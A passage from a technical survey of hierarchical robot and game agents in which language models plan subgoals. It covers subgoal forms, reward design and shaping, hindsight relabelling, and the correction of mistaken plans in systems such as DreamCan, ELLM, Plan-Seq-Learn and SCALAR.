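Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dream What I Can*, used the same policy design with several kinds of subgoal. Their own system, DreamCan, which appeared in October 2026, plans a short sequence of goal images and tries to choose ones that the robot can reach. A single distant image may give the policy too little guidance, while a complete video prescribes movements that the robot may be unable to copy.

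To train the planner, Gao and colleagues had to decide which frames of a recorded video make good subgoals. They scored how easily one state leads to another as

R(sᵢ, sⱼ) = E[γ^τ]

where τ is the number of steps needed to get from sᵢ to sⱼ, and γ is 0.95. If the journey always takes 10 steps, R is about 0.60, and if it takes 50, R is about 0.08. A second score, U, measures progress on the task. For each video, a search finds the sequence of K frames with the lowest total cost:

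Σ [ −w_r log R(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) + w_s · spacing ] − w_g U(s_K)

The cost is low when each frame is easy to reach from the one before and the last frame shows a lot of progress. The spacing term penalizes very uneven gaps between frames, and the weights w set how much each term counts. SayCan also combined usefulness with feasibility, but it scored one skill at a time from a fixed list.

In one video, a person picked up a part, dropped it and picked it up again about 100 frames later. The score between the two grasps was 0.80, because the scene was almost the same at both moments. The search could therefore skip the fumble, which evenly spaced frames might have included.

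A pretrained video generator then learned to produce such sequences from the current image and an instruction. The policy was trained separately. The table shows success rates on Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, and on the long tasks in LIBERO.

| Subgoals | Push-T | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| Sentences | 62.0% | 75.6% |
| Complete video | 70.0% | 84.0% |
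| Evenly spaced images | 72.0% | 82.4% |
| DreamCan's images | 86.0% | 91.2% |

Subgoals written as sentences helped a little on Push-T and slightly hurt performance on LIBERO-Long. Images suit Push-T better because the task depends on exactly where the robot touches the block, which is hard to put into words. Which images were chosen mattered about as much as using images instead of words. On LIBERO-Long, success fell to 78.0% when Gao and colleagues chose frames without the reachability score and to 74.2% when they chose them without the progress score.

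DreamCan's policy has only 0.1 billion parameters, but its video generator has 5 billion. Among large models that control the robot directly, π0.5 did about as well, with 86.0% and 92.4%, and Lingbot-VA did better, with 89.0% and 98.5%.

On a real two-armed robot, DreamCan folded a cardboard box in 40% of 20 attempts and packed new combinations of objects in 65%. The success rates were 10% and 20% with evenly spaced images, and 5% and 0% for the policy without subgoals. Gao and colleagues did not test sentences as subgoals on the real robot. Each round of planning took about a second, so imagining images was faster than in MineDreamer. The reachability score still comes from recordings of people controlling the robot, so it will be too optimistic if the policy is less skilful than they were.

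### When the words and the movement disagree

A readable subgoal is useful for supervision only if the robot does what it says. A planner might write "pick up the left cup" while the arm moves to the right one. In April 2026, Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, proposed a way to train the two levels to agree:

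1. For the same image and task, the planner and the policy produce several pairs, each with a written subgoal and a movement of eight steps.
2. A scoring model rates how well the words in each pair match the image and the movement.
3. Training makes the planner more likely to write the subgoal from the best-rated pair and less likely to write the one from the worst.

The third step changes only the planner. If the arm keeps going to the right cup, the planner can improve its score by writing "pick up the right cup". The robot would then describe its own actions more accurately, but it would not follow instructions any better.

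The results don't show that the method improved agreement. Wulff and colleagues compared predicted movements with recorded ones from Language Table, without running a robot. The average error was 0.045 with their method and 0.046 with ordinary training on written subgoals. When the policy received human-written subgoals, the error was still 0.043, so the error depends little on the quality of the subgoal. The planner's wording also moved further from what people had written. An off-the-shelf scoring model that compares images and text but ignores movement worked as well as the one built for the purpose.

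The method is appealing in practice because this stage of training needs no new written subgoals, although the planner and the purpose-built scoring model had already been trained on some. A direct test would count how often the robot carries out what the planner wrote, as Tang and colleagues did for Instruct-to-Act.

### Choosing between words and vectors

One argument for latent interfaces is that a vector can represent small differences in force, distance or timing that people have no words for. It can also be trained directly on the errors in the robot's actions. Behaviour tokens can be learned from unlabelled play, which is far more plentiful than play with descriptions. With either form, the planner can still reason and converse in ordinary language.

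Language is the better form for a subgoal when people or other models have to work with it. A frozen language model can write sentences without further training, so the planner is easy to replace. A latent vector works only with the policy that was trained with it, so replacing the planner requires new training. A person can also correct RT-H by typing, which has no obvious equivalent for a vector.

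| Form | Source of training pairs | How to test completion | Can a person read and correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill number | Practice or demonstrations for each skill | A test written for each skill | Yes, from a list |
| Sentence | Demonstrations with descriptions | A classifier or a vision-language model | Yes, by typing |
| Symbolic condition | Practice, with the condition as the reward | Check the condition | Yes, with some training |
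| Goal image | Any video for the goals, plus recorded actions for the policy | Compare the scene with the image | Easy to read, harder to change |
| Marked region | Recorded play with automatic outlines | Check for the interaction, such as a broken block | Yes, by pointing |
| Latent vector | Demonstrations, usually with descriptions | No direct test | No |
| Behaviour token | Recorded play without descriptions | No direct test | Only by watching what the policy does |

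Latent subgoals have no completion test, so LCB and OmniJARVIS call the planner again after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the policy has finished. This can interrupt a movement that was going well, and the planner has to judge progress from the new image.

Of these forms, only DreamCan's images come with a check that the policy can reach the goal, although a value estimate like SayCan's can provide one for a list of skills. A planner can write "pick up the left cup" even if the cup is glued to the table, and an image generator can draw the robot holding it.

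Several of these systems combine forms. ROCKET-1 sends a region together with a type of interaction, and RT-H's policy receives the original task as well as the phrase. DreamCan shows how a person might steer a planner that works in images. The user describes a preference in words, a vision-language model turns it into a scoring program, and the program picks the best of several imagined sequences. An outline and the words "pick up" would specify which of the two cups to take, but the policy would still have to work out the grip.

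## How is the low-level policy trained to reach subgoals?

A low-level policy can learn to reach subgoals by practising in its environment or by imitating recordings of people. Practice requires a reward for reaching the planner's subgoal. A programmer can write such a reward for a handful of subgoals, but a language model can generate thousands of different subgoals, and an untrained policy fails at almost all of them.

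### A reward and a value for every goal

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) trains goal-conditioned policies with a very simple reward for each goal, g:

r(s, g) = 0 if the agent has reached g, and −1 otherwise

The agent loses a point at every step until it reaches the goal, so the fastest route gives the highest total reward. The value function Q(s, a, g) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then continues towards goal g. One network estimates these values for all goals, so practice at reaching one part of a maze can help the agent reach other parts nearby.

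This reward is very sparse. In an example from the paper, the state is a row of bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a particular pattern. Standard algorithms fail when the row has more than 40 bits, because there are over a trillion patterns and the agent never reaches the right one by chance.

### Relabelling a failed attempt

Hindsight relabelling lets an agent learn from failed attempts. An agent that misses its goal has still shown how to reach the state where it ended up, so the system stores the attempt and replays it as if that state had been the goal.

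In an invented example, an agent starts at cell 0 of a corridor and has four moves to reach cell 4. It goes right, left, right and right, and finishes at cell 2.

| Step | From | Move | To | Reward if the goal is cell 4 | Reward if the goal is cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Right | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | Left | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | Right | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | Right | 2 | −1 | 0 |

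Every move looks equally bad when the goal is cell 4, but when the goal is cell 2, the last move earns 0 and the agent can work backwards from it. Ignoring discounting, moving right from cell 1 is worth 0, and moving right from cell 0 is worth −1 + 0 = −1. Moving left from cell 1 is worth −1 − 1 = −2, because it takes the agent back to cell 0. The agent has therefore learned from a failed attempt that moving right from cell 1 is better than moving left, at least when the goal is cell 2.

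The system can also use other states as replacement goals. *ACDER* (2020) reports that the best of four rules for choosing them was to pick four or eight states that the agent reached later in the same episode. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) points out that this creates a curriculum without anyone designing it. The first replacement goals are easy enough to reach by random movement, and later ones get harder as the agent improves. For example, an agent that can reliably reach cell 2 will soon end up in cells 3 and 4.

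Relabelling works only with off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions chosen for a different goal. PPO in its usual form is not off-policy. The system also needs a way to determine which goal a state satisfies. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) expresses this as a function from states to goals. The function is trivial when goals are positions in a corridor, but if they are sentences, the system needs a program or another model to describe what the agent did.

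### Learning goals from recorded play

*STEVE-1* (2023) applies relabelling to recordings of Minecraft instead of the agent's own attempts. It starts with Baker and colleagues' Minecraft policy. For each moment in a recording, it takes a later stretch of the same recording and converts it into a goal vector with MineCLIP, a model trained to match Minecraft videos with their captions. It then trains the policy to choose the player's actions when given that vector. When the agent plays, a separate network converts a written instruction into the same kind of vector.

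This method needs no reward, no practice in the game, and no written description of what the players were trying to do. But a policy that imitates players also copies their wasted moves. If the corridor episode were a recording, it would show one move left and one move right from cell 1 on the way to cell 2. An imitator would learn to choose each half the time, whereas a policy trained on the rewards would go right. Vision-language-action models that learn only from recorded actions have the same weakness.

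### Rewarding what a language model suggests

A language model can supply the goals and also help to decide when the agent has reached them. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, trained agents this way for millions of steps without any reward from the environment. Their system, ELLM, works as follows:

1. A program describes the agent's situation in words, and the language model suggests goals such as "chop a tree".
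2. After each action, the program describes what the agent has just done.
3. A frozen text model converts the description and each suggestion into vectors, c and g, and the system calculates their cosine similarity, c·g / (‖c‖ ‖g‖).
4. If the highest similarity is above a threshold, the agent receives it as a reward. Each goal can earn a reward only once per episode, so the agent can't profit from repeating an easy one.

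In a modified version of Crafter, ELLM unlocked about 6 achievements per episode, compared with fewer than 3 for agents that sought only novelty and about 9 for an agent with exact rewards for every sensible goal. Du and colleagues made the game easier to survive, but they also added many useless actions, which gave common sense more of an advantage.

About 65% of the language model's suggestions were sensible and achievable. Another 16.4% lacked common sense, but such goals made up 32.4% of those that earned the agent a reward. Excluding suggestions the agent couldn't achieve at the time would raise the 16.4% only to about 20%. These goals may have been easier to reach, or the similarity test may have matched them too loosely.

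The language model also never suggested making a wood pickaxe, and an agent rewarded only for reaching suggested goals may never learn a skill that isn't among them. The model was Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, so a current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

ELLM's reward also depends on accurate descriptions. Du and colleagues replaced the program that produced them with a captioning model trained on about 1,750 examples, and its captions often included achievements that hadn't happened. Performance fell, although ELLM still learned fairly well.

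### Rewards learned from a model's preferences

Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *MaestroMotif*, asked a language model to compare situations instead of suggesting goals. They described five NetHack skills in words, including a Descender that looks for stairs down and a Merchant that trades with shopkeepers. For each skill, Llama 3.1 70B looked at pairs of moments from recorded games and chose the one that fitted the description better. A reward function, r, then learned to predict these choices:

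P(s₁ preferred to s₂) = e^r(s₁) / (e^r(s₁) + e^r(s₂))

For example, if the reward for s₁ is 1 point higher than the reward for s₂, the predicted chance that the language model will choose s₁ is 73%. Once the system has learned r, it can compute rewards without querying the language model.

A larger Llama model wrote code that determined when each skill could start and when it had to stop. It also wrote a program to switch between the skills during training. PPO then trained a single network on all five skills, and the network received the current skill's number as an extra input. For each new task, the larger model wrote another short program that combined the trained skills, with no further training.

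| Place to reach | MaestroMotif | Reward learned from preferences for this task alone | Task reward plus game score | Llama choosing primitive actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents in the two middle columns did much worse, even with separate training for each task. A single reward for the whole journey apparently gave them too little guidance. GPT-5, using skills that Cupiał and colleagues had written as code, reached the Gnomish Mines about as often as the agent with learned skills. The two studies used different settings, but the similar figures suggest that learned skills can be useful without hand-programmed movements.

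### Rewarding progress

A policy may need guidance on the way to a subgoal as well as a reward for reaching it. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, GPT-4o writes a program that estimates a robot's progress. The program lists subtasks such as "grasp object", identifies the current one from the state, and calculates a progress score, Φ(s), for the whole task. GPT-4o writes the program once, so training doesn't have to wait for a language model. The policy also receives the name of the current subtask as a vector.

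When the agent received the progress score Φ(s) as its reward at every step, its success rate rose at first and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The agent probably learned to stay near the end of the task without finishing it. An agent that holds its progress at 0.9 for 500 steps collects a total reward of 450, and finishing early may reduce that total.

Their main method instead pays for changes in progress, with a bonus for completing the task. This is potential-based shaping, and Φ is called the potential. If the potential also depends on a goal, g, the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

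F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

As long as g stays the same, nearly everything cancels when the agent adds up its discounted rewards over T steps:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γ^(T−1) F_(T−1)
= [γΦ(s₁, g) − Φ(s₀, g)] + [γ²Φ(s₂, g) − γΦ(s₁, g)] + … + [γ^T Φ(s_T, g) − γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1), g)]
= γ^T Φ(s_T, g) − Φ(s₀, g)

If the task continues forever and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The second term depends only on where the agent started, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect how the policies rank. If the task ends, the potential of the final state must be zero for the same result to hold.

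Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form preserves the optimal policies however bad the potential is, though a bad potential can slow learning. The paper on the Progress Reward Model also proves that, for Q-learning, shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the agent's initial value estimates, so an accurate progress score is equivalent to starting the agent with better estimates.

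The researchers tested the method on two robot simulators, Meta-World and ManiSkill. On two difficult tasks, lifting a peg upright and picking an object out of a hole, it succeeded almost every time, while the other methods succeeded less than 15% of the time. One of those methods is called ELLM, but it is a new implementation that rewards the agent for completing subtasks and doesn't compare descriptions, so its result is weak evidence about Du and colleagues' original system.

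### What is left over when the subgoal changes

The progress score in that system depends only on the state, so the cancellation still holds when the agent moves on to a new subtask. Hounwanou and colleagues use a potential that depends on the current subgoal, with a language model scoring from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing it. For the algorithm they describe, this shaping does not always preserve the optimal policies, although they claimed in August 2026 that it does for any scores and any rule for changing subgoals.

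Their algorithm scores both s and s′ against the old subgoal, and only then moves to the next one. Suppose the agent completes g on reaching state s_k, and the planner replaces g with g′. The last step under g contributes γ^k Φ(s_k, g) to the total, and the first step under g′ contributes −γ^k Φ(s_k, g′). Since these are scores for different subgoals, they don't cancel:

leftover = γ^k [Φ(s_k, g) − Φ(s_k, g′)]

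The agent has just finished g, so the score for g is close to 1. It has hardly begun g′, so the score for g′ is probably close to 0. The agent therefore receives a bonus of about γ^k for every subgoal it completes, even a useless one. Because the policy influences whether and when the subgoal changes, the bonus can alter which policy is best.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for reaching a target ten steps away, with γ = 0.99. The planner's first subgoal is to fetch an item the agent doesn't need. Fetching it takes ten steps, and reaching the target from there takes another ten. Assume that each subgoal's score is 0 at the start and 1 at the end, and that the final potential is set to zero.

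| Route | True return | Leftover | Return with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the target | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Fetch the item first | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1.73 |

An agent trained with this shaping would learn to make the detour even though the direct route is better. This could easily happen in practice, because Qwen-2.5's plans in Hounwanou and colleagues' test contained several subgoals that weren't in the hand-written solutions.

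Scoring the new state against the new subgoal fixes the problem:

F = γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g)

The original proof now treats the state and subgoal together as the state, and the sum cancels again. However, the agent's score falls from about 1 to about 0 whenever it completes a subgoal, which looks like a penalty for succeeding. Adding the number of completed subgoals to the potential removes this drop.

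Hounwanou and colleagues' experiments could not have revealed the error. Their numerical check used a problem with three states and no subgoals, and they turned shaping off when they trained an agent in MiniGrid because computing the scores with the language model would have taken weeks.

The numerical check shows a smaller gap in the proof, which assumes that the task never ends. In the check, the best policy finishes in two steps, and the final potential isn't set to zero. With a potential of 1 everywhere and γ = 0.9, the value of the starting state changes from 0.90 to 0.90 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71. The 0.81 is the final term, which should have vanished. It does no harm in this check, but a potential of −10 in the final state would make it better never to finish. Scores between 0 and 1 rule out that case, but the claim covers any bounded potential.

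### Plan-Seq-Learn

Instead of adding rewards along the way, a system can give the policy less to learn. Much of what a robot arm does consists of moving through empty space, which ordinary motion-planning software already does well. Dalal, Chiruvolu and colleagues (2024), in *Plan-Seq-Learn*, use reinforcement learning only for the part that involves contact:

1. GPT-4 turns the task into a list of places and completion tests. For putting two nuts on matching pegs, the list begins with "gold nut, grasp" and "gold peg, place".
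2. A vision model finds the next place on the list, and a motion planner moves the arm there without hitting anything.
3. A learned policy takes over, using a close-up view from a camera such as one on the robot's wrist. It acts until the completion test passes or time runs out.
4. The motion planner moves the arm to the next place.

One policy handles every stage and learns from the reward for the whole task, so the stages don't need separate rewards. Dalal and colleagues compared it in simulation with their own version of SayCan, which used hand-written skills for picking and placing; a classical planner with full information about the scene; and reinforcement learning without a plan. Each learning method trained for 10,000 episodes per task.

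| Task | Stages | Plan-Seq-Learn | SayCan version | Classical planner | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in a bin | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 32% |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 2 | 97% | 27% | 35% | 2% |
| Put two nuts on their pegs | 4 | 96% | 23% | 20% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks | 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Hand-written skills were good enough for dropping a can into a bin, but not for fitting a nut over a peg, where a small error makes the part jam or miss. Training also let the policy correct for the vision model's mistakes. In a test with moderate random errors added to the can's estimated position, Plan-Seq-Learn succeeded 100% of the time, while the paper's own version of SayCan succeeded 27% of the time.

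Testing whether each stage was complete also made a large difference. On the can task, success fell from 100% to 69% when the system instead moved on after a fixed 25 steps.

The method suits tasks that alternate between free movement and short periods of contact. It would be less useful for wiping a table, which is mostly contact. Dalal and colleagues also trained a new policy for each task, so these results don't show that one policy can follow a planner's instructions on many tasks.

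### When both levels learn at once

A frozen planner has the advantage of not changing while the low-level policy is learning. If the upper level is also learning, each level keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. For example, early in training the upper level might direct a robot arm to move to a block, and the arm misses. The upper level records this as a poor subgoal. A week later the arm could reach the block easily, but the upper level is still learning from the old record.

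Singh, Bhattacharyya and Namboodiri (2024), in *LGR2*, describe this drift with the probability

p⁽ᵐ⁾(s_(t+k) | s_t, g_t)

This is the probability that the agent will be in state s_(t+k) after pursuing subgoal g_t for k steps from state s_t. It changes with each update to the low-level policy, and m counts those updates. The upper level's reward also changes if it is the total reward that the low-level policy collects during those k steps.

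Before training, LGR2 uses a language model to translate the user's instruction into settings for a reward function that depends only on the current state, the subgoal and the final goal. LGR2 then replaces the rewards in the upper level's old records with scores from this function, which don't change when the low-level policy does. It also relabels final goals in hindsight. The upper level, which is a separate network trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the subgoals rather than the language model.

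In four simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, LGR2 did better than a two-level agent that had hindsight relabelling but no language-model reward. It did much worse without hindsight relabelling because its own reward was too sparse. On a real robot, it succeeded in 30 of 50 attempts to pick up and place a block and 25 of 50 attempts at a task with a bin.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have solved only half of the problem, because the probabilities above still drift. A fixed reward can also favour a subgoal that sounds right but is beyond the low-level policy's reach. The upper level then receives only indirect evidence of the failure, from the state in which the agent ends up.

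### Skills that don't fit together

Training each skill separately avoids that instability, but a skill may then leave the agent in a bad position for the next one. For example, a robot trained only to grasp a nut may hold it at an angle that keeps it from fitting over the peg. In Plan-Seq-Learn, a bad grasp lowers the reward for the whole task, so training favors grasps that help with the next stage. Zabounidis and colleagues' SCALAR also passes returns from later skills back to earlier ones.

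Separate training can also keep a skill from getting any useful practice. When Klissarov and colleagues trained each NetHack skill in its own episodes, most of the skills did not learn to earn even their own rewards. For example, an agent training the Merchant skill rarely meets a shopkeeper if it starts every game on the first level. When the system switched between skills within an episode, it learned the simple ones first, and these took the agent to places where it could practise the harder ones. The agent also practised the Merchant skill from the kinds of states in which the other skills would later leave it.

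### Passing the test in the wrong way

A policy learns whatever behavior earns the reward, which may not be the behavior the subgoal was meant to produce. Dalal and colleagues found that two other learning methods turned on a stove burner by flicking the knob with a part of the arm other than the gripper, while Plan-Seq-Learn gripped the knob and turned it. Both movements pass a test that checks only the knob's position, but the flick could damage a real stove. Plan-Seq-Learn probably found the better movement because the motion planner had already put the gripper next to the knob.

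Potential-based shaping can stop an agent from earning reward by hovering near a goal, but it can't correct a faulty completion test because it leaves the best policies under the original reward unchanged. If the original reward treats flicking a knob as success, flicking the knob remains a good policy after shaping.

A test can also fail to detect success. In Hounwanou and colleagues' MiniGrid experiment, the test looked for keywords such as "pick up" in each subgoal, but Qwen-2.5 wrote subgoals like "Turn left to face east again". The test never passed in any of three training runs, so the policy kept receiving the first subgoal of its plan. It succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for PPO without a planner. Both policies had far too little training, and the difference could be due to chance, but a subgoal that never changes can't guide a policy through its plan. Restricting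 the planner to subgoals that the test can recognise would prevent this, as would a more flexible test.

### Turning mastered goals into skills

A planner's work would get easier if the low-level policy could gradually take on larger subgoals. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent whose low-level policy does this in Crafter. Its planner is Mistral 7B, a language model trained further with reinforcement learning, and its low-level policy is a network with only 2 million parameters.

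At first, the language model can choose only primitive actions, so to make a wood pickaxe it must direct every step, from finding a tree to making the tool. When the agent succeeds, the system joins the primitive actions into one long example and labels it with the overall goal, "make wood pickaxe". The low-level policy trains on this example as well as on the shorter ones for each subgoal. After enough successes, the policy can make the pickaxe by itself, and the language model can request one with a single command.

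The system chooses which commands to offer by estimating how likely the low-level policy is to reach each goal from the current state. A goal with a 90% chance of success appears in the list about 90% of the time. Goals with little chance of success still appear occasionally, so the system can detect when the policy has improved. SayCan used similar estimates to choose among a fixed set of skills, but here the list grows during training.

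After 30,000 upper-level decisions, HERAKLES could make a wood pickaxe in 93% of attempts. FuN, a two-level agent that passes subgoals down as vectors, succeeded in 10%, and a language model trained to choose every primitive action itself succeeded in almost none. HERAKLES also made a wood sword in 69% of attempts, although it had never trained on that goal. The shorter version of *HERAKLES* reports that replacing the words in the goals with synonyms lowered HERAKLES's average Crafter score over training by 16% and FuN's by 27%.

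The comparison with the single-level language model favors HERAKLES, because one HERAKLES decision can cover many steps of the game, while the single-level model has to make a decision at every step. Carta and colleagues also removed the enemies from Crafter. The low-level policy has to keep practising the skills it already has while it learns new ones, which takes more computation as the number of skills grows.

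## How are mistaken plans corrected from experience?

Suppose an agent in a crafting game tries to make an iron pickaxe and fails. If a zombie interrupted the agent, it can try again. If it has run out of iron, it needs a new plan that includes another trip to the mine. If the planner has the recipe wrong, and a pickaxe takes two pieces of iron instead of one, a new plan based on the same recipe will fail too. Unless the planner's belief about the recipe is corrected, the agent will bring too little iron in every later game.

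In the robot system *EMERGE-Policy* (2026), a sub-agent that detects a failure reports the evidence, the type of failure and, where possible, a likely cause. The main agent then decides whether to retry the operation, set a small recovery subgoal or revise the whole plan.

### Retrying and replanning

SayCan scored the feasibility of each skill in advance, but its language model received no feedback on whether a skill had worked. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added this feedback to the prompt. In its kitchen tests, a trained classifier reported whether each skill had succeeded, and a person listed the objects in view. The language model then chose the next skill without any change to its weights.

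Across 120 trials, some with people deliberately interfering, SayCan completed 30.8% of the tasks. Adding the classifier's reports raised success to 48.7%, and adding the list of objects as well raised it to 60.4%. Some interference required only another attempt, while some required a new plan. In a separate demonstration, the robot couldn't lift a purple block. When a person told it that the block was too heavy, the language model proposed finding a lighter one. The classifier sometimes missed a success, which made the robot repeat a finished step, or missed a failure, which made the planner continue as if the step had worked.

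A report that a step failed doesn't explain why. DEPS, a Minecraft agent that Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*, adds an explanation before each new plan:

1. When a subgoal fails, a program describes the agent's inventory and surroundings in words.
2. A language model explains the failure, for example by pointing out that the agent needs a stone pickaxe.
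3. The same model rewrites the plan with this explanation in its prompt.
4. If several subgoals could come next, a trained network estimates how many steps each would take and favours the quickest.

Wang and colleagues tested DEPS on 71 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Replanning raised the success rate on basic tasks from 28.6% to 79.8%. On tasks that required iron, it rose from 0.6% to only 2.9% after five rounds of replanning, but reached 12.6% with no fixed limit on rounds. The researchers also built a Minecraft version of Inner Monologue, which averaged 21.6% across all the tasks. DEPS averaged 39.4% without the network in step 4 and 48.6% with it. The two planners used different OpenAI models, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference.

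An agent can also get stuck without any clear failure. *Optimus-1* (Li, Xie et al., 2024) therefore uses GPT-4V, a vision-language model, to check a Minecraft agent at regular intervals. The model is given the current screen and stored examples of earlier successes and failures, and it returns one of three answers. "Complete" moves the agent to the next subgoal, "continue" keeps it on the current one, and "replan" calls for a new plan.

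Adding these checks to a bare planner raised success on stone tasks from 25.7% to 47.4%, and on iron tasks from zero to 18.1%. Stored failures helped almost as much as stored successes. On iron tasks, the full system succeeded 36.3% of the time with no examples, 47.0% with successes only, 45.5% with failures only and 53.3% with both.

Optimus-1 also stores recipes, which it collects by exploring the game and practising a few taught tasks. Without them, success on iron tasks fell from 53.3% to 24.2%, even though the agent could still replan. Better plans couldn't fix every failure. Li and colleagues attribute poor results on tasks such as building a house to the limited skill of STEVE-1, the low-level policy.

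### How SCALAR revises its skills

SCALAR, which Zabounidis and colleagues presented in March 2026, tests a language model's beliefs about a game and corrects them. It represents each skill as an operator:

o = ⟨PRE(o), EFF⁺(o), EFF⁻(o)⟩

PRE contains the preconditions, EFF⁺ contains what becomes true if the skill succeeds, and EFF⁻ contains what the skill uses up. For an iron pickaxe, the positive effect is the pickaxe, and the negative effects are the materials used up in making it.

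The system builds and trains its skills as follows:

1. GPT-5 reads a tutorial for the game and proposes skills with their preconditions and effects. The system rejects a skill if the agent could never meet its preconditions or if it adds nothing new. For the diamond task, 8 of 12 proposals passed.
2. GPT-5 writes a completion test and a reward function for each skill.
3. A classical planner, which is an ordinary search program, puts the skills in an order that meets each one's preconditions.
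4. The agent uses the skills it already has to reach a state where the new skill's preconditions hold. It then practises the new skill with PPO. The earlier skills continue to train, so the agent doesn't lose them.
5. Once the agent has succeeded at the new skill, GPT-5 compares ten successful trajectories with the skill's description. If GPT-5 changes the description, the system discards the partly trained policy and starts again.
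6. When the agent succeeds in 30% of attempts, the system moves on to the next skill.

The fifth step, trajectory analysis, is needed because the completion test checks only the positive effects. The test can confirm that the agent has a pickaxe, but not that the recipe used the expected amount of iron.

SCALAR can also save the game when a skill's preconditions first hold and begin most later attempts from there. This technique, called frontier checkpointing, keeps the agent from spending most of its practice on skills it already has. The language model isn't used while the policies train, so model calls for all the experiments cost $2.83 in total.

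### Why the endpoints can mislead

Comparing the agent's inventory before and after a successful attempt is not enough to correct a mistaken plan. Zabounidis and colleagues illustrate this with an invented recipe in which an iron pickaxe requires three pieces of iron, but the planner believes that two are enough. Most attempts fail, but occasionally there is some ore nearby, and the policy picks up a third piece before making the pickaxe.

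The full trajectory shows that the agent began this attempt with two pieces of iron and had three before the count dropped and it ended with a pickaxe. The starting inventory and the final result alone seem to confirm the mistaken recipe. This is a selection problem, because the successful attempts are the ones in which the agent happened to make up for the planner's mistake.

Even a full trajectory doesn't prove that everything in it was necessary, since an agent may carry a sword throughout a successful attempt without ever needing it. GPT-5 is instructed to correct amounts that the trajectory disproves, but to keep a requirement that merely goes unused in one attempt. This avoids removing useful tools, though it can also keep unnecessary ones.

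The analysis lowered the estimate of the wood needed for a diamond from 19 to 9, the amount the agent actually needed, and made similar cuts for stone and iron. The agent could then spend more of its practice finding and mining the diamond.

### Where SCALAR wins and loses

Zabounidis and colleagues compared SCALAR with six reinforcement-learning agents without a language model. Each agent trained for one billion steps. The first two tasks in the table come from Craftax-Classic and the others from the full version of Craftax.

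| Task | Best agent without a language model | SCALAR | SCALAR without checkpoints | SCALAR without checkpoints or trajectory analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect diamond | 46.9% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 67.3% |
| Eat plant | 55.3% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 0.0% |
| Enter dungeon | 96.5% | 58.4% | 58.9% | 22.9% |
| Enter Gnomish Mines | 0.0% | 9.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Removing the checkpoints made no difference on the diamond task, so the fall from 88.2% to 67.3% comes from removing trajectory analysis. SCALAR's lead over the other agents also comes from training only the skills that lead to its goal. The other agents earned rewards for every achievement in the game, including swords that don't help to get a diamond.

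To eat a plant, the agent has to keep eating, drinking and sleeping for the roughly 600 steps the plant takes to ripen, a requirement the game's manual leaves out. GPT-5 couldn't work this out from the manual, and the agent never succeeded without trajectory analysis. However, a version of SCALAR with a transformer policy scored zero even with trajectory analysis, and Zabounidis and colleagues haven't found out why.

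SCALAR did worse than all six other agents at entering the dungeon. An agent can reach the entrance without fighting the zombies and skeletons above ground, so fighting never appeared among the prerequisites and SCALAR got little practice at it. The other agents earned rewards for fighting, and the experience helped them survive. Trajectory analysis couldn't correct this because successful attempts didn't show that the agent needed to fight. The type of policy also mattered, and the transformer version, which has a memory of what it has seen, entered the dungeon 85.2% of the time.

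The Gnomish Mines show the opposite side of this trade-off. An agent must kill eight orcs before it can enter them, and SCALAR trained killing the orcs as a separate skill. None of the other agents entered the mines.

### Changing the rules of the game

To test whether SCALAR could correct an assumption that had become false, Zabounidis and colleagues changed one recipe at a time and measured how often the agent collected a diamond.

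| Change | PPO | SCALAR without further analysis | SCALAR with analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Iron pickaxe needs 2 iron | 5.1% | 5.4% | 86.1% |
| Iron pickaxe needs 2 wood | 14.8% | 61.0% | 81.8% |
| Table needs 3 wood | 32.8% | 0.7% | 86.7% |
| Iron sword needs 3 iron | 3.1% | 88.1% | 87.0% |

This test is stronger evidence than the main comparison that SCALAR can correct a mistaken assumption, because the researchers introduced the error themselves and knew its cause. When the pickaxe needed two pieces of iron, SCALAR failed almost every time until the analysis corrected the recipe. Changing the sword recipe made little difference, as expected, because the agent doesn't need a sword to mine a diamond.

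The method relies on the agent occasionally succeeding by luck. With the two-iron pickaxe, the uncorrected agent still succeeded 5.4% of the time, and those attempts could reveal the new recipe. If a skill almost never works, GPT-5 has to examine failed attempts and suggest what is missing, which is harder because a failure shows only that something went wrong.

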